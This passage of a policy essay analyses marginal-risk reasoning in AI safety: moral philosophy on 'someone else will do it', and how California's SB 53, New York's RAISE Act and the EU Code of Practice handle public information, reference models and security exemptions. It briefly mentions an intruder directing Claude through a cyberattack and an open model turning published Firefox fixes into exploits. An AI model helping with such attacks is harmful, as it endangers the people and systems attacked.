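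Gallagher thinks the downward pressure is stronger and that rules companies write for themselves will converge on the weakest. The evidence so far shows only that competition has weakened one company's promises about future models. Anthropic gave up its commitment to pause, citing competition. But it also says it will maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever others do, and no company is known to have weakened a safeguard by citing a competitor's. The weaker promise may matter later if future models turn out to be dangerous.

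### "If I don't do it, someone else will"

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined the reasoning behind these clauses in a 1975 paper, *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. One of his examples is a scientist offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did the work, but says that an equally good colleague will take the job if he refuses.

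Glover separated this from a second excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. His example was a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits then develop moral doubts, so on the next raid each takes a single bean from each villager's bowl of a hundred beans. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the villagers are as hungry as before. Glover concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each person is responsible for a share of it, even if the share is too small to notice.

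That argument works against a company whose release adds "only" 5%, but not against one whose release adds nothing because an equal model is already out. Glover judged actions by their consequences and accepted that the scientist's excuse can sometimes be sound. But he thought people use it too readily because they forget the side effects of their actions, such as encouraging others to follow. Williams and colleagues have side effects of this kind in mind when they warn of a race.

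Derek Parfit gave a different reply in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), arguing that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. In his example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed. The victim would have died even if one of them had not fired, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. By that standard, the developers of models A and B are together responsible for the 30 additional successes, even though withholding only one of the models would have prevented none of them.

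Parfit's principle is more useful for assigning blame than for deciding what to do. Its critics say that if model B is permanently available, the developer of A can't help anybody by holding back and so has no reason to. One possible answer is that the developer can still affect the result in other ways, such as proposing an agreement with its competitors or asking for regulation that binds all of them. Anthropic's old clause included a promise to ask for such regulation, and its new policy requires the company to report these efforts if it relies on the marginal argument. A company that uses the argument while opposing joint rules is in a weaker position, because it helps maintain the situation it uses as an excuse.

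Some philosophers reject judging an act by the difference it makes. In 1973, Bernard Williams described George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological warfare but is offered a job researching it. If George refuses, a more enthusiastic chemist will get the job. Judged by consequences alone, George should accept and work slowly. Williams thought this ignored the importance of George himself doing what he believes to be wrong. Anthropic makes an argument similar to the one for accepting the job, that the alternative to a careful company at the forefront of AI is a careless one. This argument depends on the careful company staying more careful than its competitors, which the competitor clauses make harder to guarantee.

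Courts usually ask whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's conduct. In the earlier example of the five asbestos mines, that test would clear all five owners, and the worker would have no claim against anyone even though every owner was careless. Some legal systems therefore reject the excuse by dropping the test when several parties contribute to the same harm.

Williams and colleagues suggest that AI companies could face similar claims, for instance when several models contribute to sexual images of the same person. They also point out a risk specific to the competitor clauses. A company that recognises a danger, installs safeguards and later weakens them can hardly say it didn't foresee the harm. OpenAI's public acknowledgement would be evidence against the company.

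The analogy fits accidents better than misuse. In an accident, the AI company's own product does the harm, much as the mine owners exposed the worker directly. But when a third person decides to misuse the model, courts may treat that decision as breaking the chain of responsibility.

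## Laws that leave out publicly available information

Laws in California and New York, and a European code, specify which risks an AI developer must assess before any harm occurs. Both states exclude some public information from their definitions of catastrophic risk. The European code doesn't, but it reduces some duties for models that are similar to or weaker than existing ones.

A hypothetical case shows how the rules differ. A man wants to make a chemical weapon and asks an AI model for help. The model gathers material from a dozen public sources, discards what is wrong or irrelevant, adapts the rest to the equipment he owns, and corrects his mistakes as he works. Every general fact it uses is already public. We can call this the tutor model, because it teaches as well as informs.

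### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy from a database of AI laws, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

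- give expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The definition then excludes risk from information that the model outputs if the public can already get the same information, in a "substantially similar form", without using a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose AI model). A developer therefore can't rely on the exclusion by pointing to GLM-5.3 or any other chatbot. In Alaga and Chen's terms, this is close to a pre-AI baseline. However, a website that publishes a chatbot's answer is arguably not a foundation model, so the exclusion could widen as more AI-written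 text appears online.

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments when they release a model. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. These duties depend on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk", which leaves out risks from publicly available information. If a chatbot copied a public manual word for word and somebody used the copy to kill 60 people, the developer would apparently not have to report the deaths.

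### Comparing facts or comparing answers

Whether the exclusion covers the tutor model depends on what "substantially similar form" means, and SB 53 doesn't define it.

The developer could argue that the exclusion applies because each fact the model used is in a public source. California's attorney general could argue that the exclusion doesn't cover the answer as a whole, because no public source contains a procedure selected from a dozen documents, fitted to this man's equipment and corrected for his mistakes.

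Comparing whole answers fits the text better. The exclusion requires a similar form, and that requirement would mean little if scattered facts were enough. The main definition also covers "expert-level assistance", much of which consists of applying published knowledge to a particular problem, so excluding all help based on published facts would leave little of that part of the definition. And a remark about what this man did wrong yesterday isn't public information.

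This comparison can also be taken too far. Models usually reword their sources, so if any rewording took an answer outside the exclusion, the exclusion would cover almost nothing. A plain paraphrase of a manual should still count as similar. If a textbook has already gathered the same material, gathering it again isn't new in form either, and the only differences left are the adaptation and the corrections.

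The exclusion would probably not matter for a cyberattack, because SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and a person who directs each step provides that oversight. The intruder who gave Claude instructions as short as "recon this" would be a harder case.

### Reasons for the exclusion, and the main objection

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the bill, lists the exclusion of publicly available information among several changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Others were dropping mandatory independent audits and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The list gives no reason for exempting public information in particular.

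Laws may leave out publicly available information to protect free expression. The US Constitution protects the publication of most factual information, and a state that allows a chemistry book in its libraries would struggle to justify barring a chatbot from repeating a page of it. Another possible reason is that developers shouldn't be held responsible for everything in a library. If they were, their easiest response might be to refuse chemistry students' questions. The exclusion also fits the idea of marginal risk, since a copy of a page adds little for someone who already has the page.

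SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess risks and disclose what they find, so the free-expression argument against it is weaker than it would be against a law that punished particular answers. The comparison with a library also doesn't fit an AI that acts as a tutor, because a librarian may fetch the right book but doesn't adapt it to the reader's equipment or watch for errors.

Critics can therefore object that the exclusion treats information as usable just because it is available. The evidence partly supports this objection. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, AI users answered biology questions far more accurately than people who could search the same internet. Mozilla had published every Firefox fix that GLM-5.3 turned into an attack, but not the attacks themselves. A developer that applied the exclusion to each fact separately could leave out the work where AI adds the most.

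### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The law now uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats the exclusion word for word, so the same question about the tutor model arises there.

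Enforcement is stricter in New York. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules, so it might clarify "substantially similar form" before a court does. Starting in 2028, the office must also report every year and recommend any changes the law needs. California's annual review of definitions covers which models and developers the law applies to, but not what counts as a catastrophic risk.

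The New York law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person or factor was responsible for a harm. The tutor model's developer could argue that the man would have succeeded with a library or a competitor's model. The law doesn't require a court to accept that argument.

Both states require large developers to follow their own frameworks and forbid materially false statements about doing so, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This gives the voluntary competitor clauses some legal force. For example, OpenAI could face a penalty if it lowered its safeguards and falsely claimed that they were still stronger than a competitor's.

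### Barriers to entry in the European Code

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for providers of the most advanced models. The independent experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that these duties would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

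The chapter has no exclusion for public information. Signatories must consider whether a model could enable a chemical attack, including by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious people. The tutor model could do that without revealing any new facts. A model that only recited a public page probably wouldn't, so in that simple case the test can give a similar result to California's exclusion. The same wording applies to large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not a human directs the model.

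A signatory may release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable. It has to set measurable levels of capability, allow a safety margin for errors in its tests, and explain its decision to the EU's AI Office. It also has to gather information from outside the model, for instance by searching the web or studying what other models can do.

### Models similar to one already judged safe

Under the Code, a developer can do less work when its new model resembles a "safe reference model". The reference model must have either passed a full risk assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, and there must be no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The developer must also have "sufficient visibility" into how the reference model works and what it can do. The Code treats a developer as having this visibility into its own models, and into another company's model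 if the developer has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the parameters.

The new model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which it could cause the harm.
- It scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk.
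- It has no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could materially increase the risk.

The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation for that risk. If the model qualifies for every risk, the developer also doesn't have to send the AI Office an updated report every six months. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

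This is much safer than using the least careful competitor as the baseline. If the tutor model only matched a notoriously dangerous open model, its developer couldn't use the open model as the reference, because there would be good reason to consider the open model's risks unacceptable.

Small increases could still build up if each similar model became the reference for the next, as in the example of ten releases. The Code seems to prevent this by requiring a reference model to have passed the full assessment, which rules out models that skipped part of it. But models on the market before July 2025 can serve as references without having passed it.

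### Weaker security when a better model is free

The Code has a different rule for theft. Signatories must secure a model's parameters unless its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, so an equally capable model isn't exempt. A thief gains little by stealing a model that is worse than a free one.

The Code doesn't require anyone to judge the downloadable model safe, so one careless release can exempt every weaker model from these security rules. It also doesn't specify whether "inferior" means worse overall or worse at each dangerous task. Suppose the tutor model is worse than GLM-5.3 at most things but better at chemistry. If its developer claimed the exemption based on overall ability, someone who stole the model might get better help with chemical weapons than any free model offers.

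Williams and colleagues think the exemption allows companies to use open models as the baseline for security. They are less sure whether companies may also use competitors' models as the baseline for safeguards against misuse, such as refusals. One of the researchers, Markus Anderljung, helped draft the Code as a vice-chair, so outsiders are unlikely to find the answer obvious.

The text offers support for both sides. It contains an explicit exemption for security but none for misuse safeguards, which suggests the drafters didn't intend one. The levels of risk also depend mainly on what the model itself can do, which a competitor's release doesn't change. But a developer must judge the risk "stemming from the model", and it could argue that little risk stems from a model when attackers have an equally good alternative. The Code suggests studying other models on the market but doesn't explain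 how the results should affect the decision.

### American federal policy on open weights

In 2024, the US government considered whether to restrict open-weight models. The NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, advised against prohibiting their release at that time, partly because a ban would limit the evidence that researchers and regulators could collect. It did not rule out later restrictions, and it recommended that the government monitor the risks, starting by collecting evidence on what the models could do.

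Federal policy has since continued to favour open models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged their development, and the Commerce Department's licence requirement of June 2026 applied to two closed models. The government has also done some of the monitoring that the NTIA wanted, including CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2. But the NTIA gave its advice two years before an open model could write exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does, so the advice is little help in judging whether such a release is acceptable now.

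### What the tutor model's developer would have to show

The table lists what the developer would need to show to avoid or reduce its duties under each rule.

| Rule | What it examines | What the developer would need to show |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, main definition | Assistance | The model doesn't give expert-level help, or wouldn't materially contribute to a catastrophe |
| SB 53 and RAISE, exclusion | Information | The same information is public in a similar form, from a source other than an AI model |
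| EU Code, similar models | Capabilities and safeguards | The model is no more dangerous than an acceptable reference model |
| EU Code, security exemption | Capabilities | A more capable model is free to download |

Under the state laws, the developer makes the first judgement and publishes a summary. The exclusion doesn't specify who must prove that a similar public source exists. A signatory to the European Code must justify its decision to the AI Office, normally by the time of release, and state what would make the justification invalid.

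A list of web pages containing every fact would support the exclusion only if the facts are compared one by one. To show that the tutoring adds nothing, the developer would need a trial where similar people attempt harmless versions of the task, some with the model and some with only the internet. The internet-only group matches California's baseline well if it can't use other AI models. OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with Kimi K2 would not help, because Kimi K2 is also a foundation model.

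Such a trial could easily be inconclusive, as the eight-week laboratory study was. The developer of the tutor model would then struggle to prove that the model's help adds nothing, so it would have to rely mainly on a generous reading of "substantially similar form".
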